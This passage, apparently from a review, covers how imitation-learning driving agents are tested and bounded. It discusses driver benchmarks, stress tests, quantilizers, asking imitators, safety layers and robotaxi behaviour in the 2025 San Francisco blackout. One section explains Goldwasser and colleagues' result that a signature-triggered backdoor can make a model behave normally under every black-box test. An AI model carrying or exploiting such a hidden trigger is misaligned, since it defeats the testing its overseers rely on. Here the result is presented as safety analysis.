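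An agent can drive through the same simulated emergencies as human participants, so the two can be compared directly. But participants know that nobody can get hurt, and they may be more alert than usual because they expect something to happen. The studies are also small. *Ozone* (2026) reports on ten drivers and ten emergencies. If each driver met each emergency once, the study would have only 100 encounters, and about a 1% chance of including a mistake that drivers make once in 10,000 encounters.

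Reconstructed crashes show how people behave in real danger, but they leave out the drivers who avoided a crash. Researchers can partly correct for this by including recordings of near-crashes.

Another approach is to build a model of a good driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) uses a model called NIEON, which represents a sober driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Its reaction times come from human data. The researchers placed the model in reconstructions of fatal crashes, in the role of the driver who had to respond to someone else's surprising action. It reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

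NIEON is a demanding standard because every real driver sometimes looks away. It also benefits from hindsight, since the program simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. Waymo requires its software to do about as well as NIEON or better in each group of scenarios, but not in every version. The company doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the results don't give a crash rate. They also don't measure resemblance to ordinary drivers, and software that imitated those drivers perfectly, including their glances away from the road, would probably fail.

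Regulators also use driver models. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car to perform at least as well as a "careful and competent" human driver. The regulation describes two models of such a driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) concludes that these models need substantial improvement, partly because they don't properly reflect how urgent a situation is.

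A model trained on human driving is not necessarily a better reference. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021), researchers trained a driver model on each of 3,279 human lane changes and then put it back into the same conditions. It crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases, so almost any agent would look safe if judged against it.

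### A licensing test and a driving intelligence test

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, combine a list of known dangers with a search for unknown ones. They tried both on Autoware.Universe, a free self-driving program. Autoware.Universe doesn't imitate people, but the same tests would work on software that does, because they treat the software as a black box.

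The first part, the *driver licensing test*, has 14 scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road. These represent 71.5% of crashes in the type of urban driving the team studied. Each scenario has 33 to 84 versions, and the software drives each version three times. The software fails a scenario if it has a collision in any run.

The team used human driving data to rate the difficulty of each version. For cut-ins, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a crash and compared this with the braking in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. A version is high-risk if fewer than 1% of the recorded drivers braked that hard, and the team left out versions that required harder braking than any of those drivers had shown. This measures how unusual the required braking is, not how often people would crash, since many of the recorded drivers could presumably have braked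 harder if they had needed to.

Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It avoided a pedestrian on a crosswalk in all 50 versions but failed 26 of the 33 versions in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. It failed all 51 versions in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane. An overall success rate would not have shown these differences.

In the second part, the *driving intelligence test*, the software drives whole laps through simulated city traffic. The other vehicles make dangerous moves more often than usual, and the team uses importance sampling to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. After about 3,500 laps, the estimate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. The average human driver in the team's data had 3.00 per million miles, about a thousandth of the software's rate.

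The laps also revealed failures that nobody had listed. In one small roundabout, the software sometimes got stuck after another vehicle edged into its path. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a tester would have been unlikely to write a scenario for it. The software's developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

Liu and colleagues also tried the licensing test on a real Tesla, which passed all ten cases across two scenarios. They present this only as a demonstration that the method works on a test track. Ten passes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

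Testing only extreme situations would miss many failures. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. The Waymo imitator also failed mostly in scenes of ordinary difficulty.

### What a pass supports

Passing a stress test is good evidence about the kinds of situation it covers, if there were enough trials of each, but much weaker evidence about other kinds. Suppose a self-driving car never crashed in situations like the 14 licensing scenarios, but crashed ten times as often as people in all others. Those other situations account for 28.5% of human crashes, so the car would crash 2.85 times as often as people overall.

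Even within a kind of situation it lists, the licensing test varies only some of the details. It defines each cut-in by two numbers, the difference in speed and the distance between the cars, so a pass is weaker evidence about a cut-in by a truck with a swinging trailer. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examines this problem for UN Regulation 157 by comparing how driver models perform in recorded scenes and in simplified versions of them.

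Whether a system passes also depends on how closely the test resembles real use. Artificial camera images could make an imitator fail for reasons unrelated to the emergency, or leave out the glare that would make it fail in real use. Waymo's collision tests have mostly used sensor data recorded on a test track, which keeps realistic noise in the input.

A stress test is even less reliable if the model was trained on its cases. KataGo learned to resist the attacks in its training data but remained vulnerable to close variations. An imitator trained on a published list of emergencies could likewise handle those emergencies and still fail in similar ones. A developer can guard against this by keeping some kinds of state out of training and using them only for the final test.

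A search that finds no failures may have missed some. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that sometimes no practical search could succeed. They consider a dishonest developer who adds a *backdoor*, a hidden way to control a model's output. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model gives the output the developer wants if the input contains a valid signature, and behaves normally otherwise.

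A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, that would take far too much computation. So a tester who can only choose inputs and observe outputs can't distinguish the altered model from the original. If someone altered a cloned driving policy this way, its human-likeness score, estimated failure rate and stress-test results would all stay the same.

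The theorem means that no feasible amount of black-box testing can prove that an agent behaves well in every state. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such backdoors. Someone has to plant one, and a valid signature would almost never appear by accident, so the backdoor poses a practical risk only if someone with the key uses it. For certain training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to plant a backdoor that even someone with the model's complete weights and training data can't detect.

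## Imitators with limits built in

Black-box tests can't prove that an agent behaves well in every state, so some researchers build a limit into the agent instead. Such a limit depends on things such as a person who can answer questions or an accurate model of how cars move, rather than on a high human-likeness score.

### An imitator that asks for help

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* acts alone only when it has good reason to think the person might do the same. Cohen and colleagues give it a list of possible models of the person, each with a prior weight, and no training data. It then repeats four steps:

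1. Each time the person acts, multiply every model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Rank the models by weight and keep the plausible ones. The model in place n stays if wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + … + wₙ), where α is a small number that sets the level of caution. A smaller α keeps more models.
3. Give each action a the lowest probability that any kept model π gives it after the history h: P(act alone and choose a) = min π(a | h).
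4. Ask the person to choose with the probability that is left over: θ = 1 − Σ min π(a | h), where the sum runs over all actions.

Suppose an obstacle appears, and the imitator has kept two models of a driver.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Steer left | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Steer right | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.70, so the imitator asks for help with probability 0.30. If model 1 is correct, the driver never steers right, and neither does the imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave the two models equal weight would steer right 15% of the time.

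This protection lasts as long as the imitator keeps the true model of the person among its candidates. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model is kept forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also prove that the expected sum of θ³ over an infinite run is finite, so the imitator queries the person less and less often.

Their theorem about unlikely events covers things that the person does occasionally. If the person would cause a bad event with probability p in a run of t steps, the chance that the imitator causes it while the true model is still among the kept ones is at most

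t²s / [log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3))]³

where s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³ and x = t²s/(27p). As p gets smaller, x grows and the limit falls toward zero. It falls very slowly, though, because x appears only inside a logarithm.

### The theorem applied to a toy run

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency with three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the demonstrator sends four yes-or-no instructions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and instruction, the demonstrator says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² (531,441) possible models. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't match that client's tastes, or immediately if a recommendation lacks a feature the client always wants.

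With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per 32,768-step run, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. Clients needed a restaurant in about 12,300 steps per run, so the imitator handled about 96% of requests without asking. But 20 runs without losing a client are statistically compatible with losing one in as many as 14% of runs, so a proof would add a lot of assurance.

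The proof gives a strong bound for one kind of mistake, which is leaving out a feature that a client always wants. Because the demonstrator never does this, the chance that the imitator ever will is at most α/w, or about 5 in a billion if all the models start with equal weight.

For events that the demonstrator sometimes causes, the theorem gives no useful limit here. With 17 possible actions, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ and t²s is about 2 × 10⁵⁹. The limit drops below 100% only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is less than 1 in 10^N, where N is about 27 quintillion. Nothing that can happen in the toy is that unlikely, since even the least likely complete run has probability about 1 in 10^102,000. Raising α as far as w doesn't change this, and any higher value would make the guarantee about the kept models empty.

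A more direct calculation gives a tighter limit, but one still too loose to be useful. As long as the true model is among the kept ones, the imitator's probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the person's. These factors multiply over a run, and their product is at most e raised to the sum of all the θs. If that sum is 487, this limit is about 10²¹¹. The evidence that the imitator does well on ordinary requests therefore comes from the experiment, not from either calculation.

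The theorems also rest on two assumptions. The first is that the true policy is on the list of models. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic in many settings, since a computer model will never match a person exactly. They think it plausible that a close approximation on the list would be enough, but they haven't proved it. The second assumption is that the developer sets α correctly, a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true policy. The developer has to guess that weight, because nobody knows which policy is the true one. If α is too high, the imitator may discard the true model, and if α is too low, the imitator asks too many questions.

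The questions also take up a person's time. The toy imitator asked on 1.5% of steps. At that rate, a car running at ten steps a second would need an answer about every seven seconds. Nobody has tested the full method outside toy settings because it requires too much computation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues say a practical approximation is an open problem. They suggest a group of separately trained models as a possible step, but hesitate to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant explanations.

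*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that works with any k models whose probabilities a developer can read. It picks a model at random, samples an output from it, and accepts the output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the method rejects a set number of outputs in a row, it gives no answer. Its safety depends on at least some number s of the models being safe. If the models all learned from the same recordings, they may share the same mistake, just as separately written aircraft programs can fail on the same inputs.

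### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

A pure imitator can't do a job much better than the people it copies. A *quantilizer* gives up some of the safety of imitation to get better results. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. The agent starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as what a person would do, ranks the actions by how useful it expects them to be, and picks at random from the top fraction f (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

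Selecting from the top fraction makes each remaining action 1/f times as likely as before. If a bad event has probability p under the trusted distribution, its probability under the quantilizer is therefore

q ≤ p/f

This limits the probability ratio to 1/f. Suppose careful drivers would choose a plan that crosses a closed railway barrier on one trip in a million. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of plans would choose such a plan on at most one trip in 10,000. It would reach that limit if crossing the barrier saved so much time that all such plans ranked in the top 1%. At that limit, a fleet making 144,000 trips a day would cross closed barriers about 14 times a day instead of about once a week.

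The calculation assumes the agent chooses a plan for the whole trip at once. If it instead chooses an action at every step, the ratios multiply, as a theorem in *SPoRt* (2025) shows. An agent that picked from the better half of its actions ten times a second could make some events a billion times as likely within three seconds.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. Suppose careful drivers never cross a closed barrier, but an imperfect imitator of them crosses one on 1 trip in 1,000. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of the imitator's actions could cross the barrier on 10% of trips. That is within the guaranteed limit of 100 times the imitator's rate, but it exceeds any multiple of the human rate, which is zero. New situations are a particular problem, because even an ideal imitator gives some probability to simple, inhuman plans, and the quantilizer may rank those plans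 at the top.

In theory, using the cautious imitator as the base fixes this. It assigns no action a higher probability than the person does, as long as the true model is among those it keeps. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under that condition, an agent with a small KL divergence from the cautious imitator is at least as close to the person as it is to the imitator. The agent must be allowed to refuse to act, and should ideally ask for help when it does.

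*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, argues that quantilizing adds little to a good imitator, because any extra power comes from choosing actions that are less typical of people. Picking the best of 1,000 samples also takes 1,000 times as much computation as drawing one, but amounts to only about 10 bits of selection. A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be a safer alternative to agents that maximize a goal, not a way to make imitators safer.

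Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared all three kinds of agent in simple simulated games. In one game, a robot had to hop forward, but its reward measured only how far it leaned forward. An agent that maximized this reward leaned over and fell. Carey built approximate quantilizers by ranking human recordings by reward and cloning only the highest-ranked ones. A clone of the top 1% hopped substantially better than a clone of all the recordings. In the other two games, a car on a hill and video pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation but still beat the maximizer.

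The formula q ≤ p/f did not apply exactly in these tests because Carey's networks only approximated the selected recordings. Selecting the top 1% of the 3,835 hopping recordings also leaves about 38, so there are even fewer examples of recovery from rare trouble.

A limit on total harm needs another condition. The forum post *when to use quantilization* points out that the guarantee about expected performance assumes an action's hidden effects can be very bad but not very good. Otherwise, large harms and large benefits could cancel out in the average of the human actions, and the quantilizer might select only the harmful ones. The formula for a single named event doesn't have this problem.

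A newer method chooses the ratio limit from data. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy and an untested one that earns more reward, and combine them:

new policy ∝ min(untested policy, β × safe policy)

The method raises β step by step until the estimated risk reaches a limit set by the user. It estimates the risk by reweighting recorded actions of the safe policy, much as importance sampling does. In an artificial molecule design task, an uncontrolled model soon proposed infeasible sequences more than 80% of the time. The method controlled this rate, and some of the looser limits, above 60%, gave slightly better designs than no limit.

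Those are very high failure rates for a car. The calculation adds one imaginary action with the worst possible outcome to the n recorded ones, so it can't certify a failure rate below 1/(n + 1). Certifying a rate of one in a million would take at least a million recorded actions. Prinster and colleagues also say that their guarantee is an average over situations and may fail if the mix of situations changes. Because it is an average, it doesn't limit what happens in any one rare situation.

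### Checking every action before it happens

A *safety layer* is a final stage of the policy that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The safety network in NeuralNDE had a similar function, but its corrections were learned, so it had no safety proof. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) uses a check that has one.

The method treats an action as safe if, after taking it, the car still has at least one maneuver that avoids a collision however the other drivers move within set limits on speed and acceleration. The imitator first proposes a forward and a sideways acceleration. The program divides all possible accelerations into a grid of boxes. For the acceleration at the center of each box, it checks whether one of a few emergency maneuvers, such as hard braking, would still avoid a collision.

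To show that a whole box of actions is safe, the program uses a limit on how quickly the safety margin can shrink as the action changes. For example, if the action at the center of the box leaves a margin of 2 meters, and changing the acceleration by one unit can reduce that margin by at most 4 meters, then every action within half a unit of the center is also safe. If the proposed action lies in a safe box, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer moves it to the nearest safe box.

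The car also stores the last emergency maneuver that passed the check and carries it out if no box is safe at the next step. A car that starts with at least one safe action therefore stays safe throughout the period the check covers, provided the assumptions hold.

Geiger and Straehle tested this on about 1,500 recorded highway trajectories. The table shows results for one type of policy, with distances averaged over four seconds.

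| Method | Distance from the human's path | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.44 | 11% |
| Imitation with a penalty for collisions | 0.53 | 11% |
| Safety layer added after training | 0.59 | 0% |
| Safety layer in training and use | 0.57 | 0% |

A developer who chose the policy that stayed closest to the human's path would have picked one that crashed or left the road in 11% of runs. The safety layer prevented this but took the car further from the recorded drivers' paths. Some of this deviation may be unnecessary caution, because its check is designed for the worst that other drivers could do, and people often manage with less room.

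Adding the layer only after training can cause another problem. In Geiger and Straehle's example, an imitator drifts too close to the car in front. It has learned to correct this by dropping back, but the added layer might force it onto the side strip, where it could stay because it has no data on how to return. They prove that the total error from such mistakes can grow with the square of the trip length. If the layer is included in training, the error grows only in proportion to the length, provided the trained imitator's overall behavior is close enough to the person's. In the experiment, the difference between the two approaches was small.

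The proof requires an accurate description of how the car responds to its controls, where the other vehicles and the edges of the road are, and how fast the other vehicles can accelerate. If ice doubles the stopping distance, or the program has no description of a mattress falling off a truck, the proof doesn't cover what happens. Geiger and Straehle also removed vehicles once they were behind the car, so the guarantee doesn't cover being hit from behind.

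The method scales poorly to actions with many parts. Dividing each part into ten gives 100 boxes for two accelerations, but 10 million for the seven joints of a robot arm. The test used real traffic recordings, which are better evidence than a toy game, but the other vehicles couldn't react and the car drove only in simulation.

### Stopping or asking in unfamiliar states

An agent might also learn to recognize unfamiliar states and be careful in them. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut, 2026) sets out a research program on this. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear table and now finds a vase in the way. The training data don't show whether breaking the vase is acceptable, so the robot should ask someone, or do something safe until help arrives.

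Plaut's group tested the idea in CoinRun, a game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and kept running to the right. They then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of a level, and compared ways of deciding when to hand over.

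Several standard methods for detecting unfamiliar states, including one that measured disagreement among a group of trained networks, did no better than asking for help at random. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when it gave a low probability even to its best action. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, which worked because an agent that has been playing for a long time has probably missed the coin. Plaut notes that this would not work if reaching the wrong goal did immediate harm.

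The CoinRun agent learned from rewards, not from people, but the result also matters for imitators. Heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand wall fit the training data equally well. Cohen and colleagues' asking imitator would keep both explanations if both were on its list, and ask when they disagreed. A few trained networks, however, might all have learned to run to the wall, and would then agree on the wrong action. This possibility supports Cohen and colleagues' reluctance to rely on such a group.

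Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, found that disagreement among networks was also a poor guide to danger in a driving simulator. It failed to signal trouble when the car in front suddenly turned right and a human supervisor wanted to take over, but it triggered a request for help at a curve the agent could already handle.

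The agent learned to predict when the supervisor would want to take over. The training program gives a value of −1 to the person's action in a state and +1 to the agent's action if the two differ by more than a set amount. It also passes these values back to earlier moments, so that the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake. Compared with an earlier method based on uncertainty, this was 40% better on both learning efficiency and the human effort spent on takeovers. But the agent learns when to ask from states in which a person has already helped, so the result is weaker evidence about novel states.

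Plaut also describes two theorems. In one, an agent can ask a mentor for help and can make irreparable mistakes. As the run gets longer, its average loss of reward compared with the mentor and its rate of asking for help both approach zero. In the other, the agent has no mentor and either acts or chooses a safe fallback. It explores gradually outward from familiar states and avoids the most unfamiliar ones. Both theorems limit lost reward, not the probability of a specified event. They also assume that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a state is and that similar states call for similar behavior. The CoinRun results suggest that current detectors are far from meeting the first assumption.

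Some evidence comes from more varied tasks. Plaut's group told 12 language models that they could quit during 144 simulated tasks with software tools. With precise instructions on when to quit, the models' average safety score rose by 0.40 on a 0-to-3 scale, and their helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The researchers didn't test a prompt that asked for safety without mentioning quitting, so it isn't clear how much the option to quit contributed.

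On December 20, 2025, a power failure put traffic lights out across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the traffic jams.

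Each request may have been sensible, but the requests were not independent. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every three hours, and each answer takes a minute. About six people will be busy answering at any time. If a blackout makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 200 people. The theorem about the asking imitator implies that the imitator asks less and less often over its lifetime, but it doesn't rule out a thousand copies asking in the same minute.

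The same event can also cut the cars off from their helpers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the failure disrupted cellular networks too, and warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block roads in an earthquake or fire. A commentary from Stanford Law School's CIS adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the remote helpers deal with each car separately. A developer can't assume that stopping is safe for a whole fleet because it is safe for one car on a quiet street. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo said three days after the outage that it would improve how its software handles power failures.
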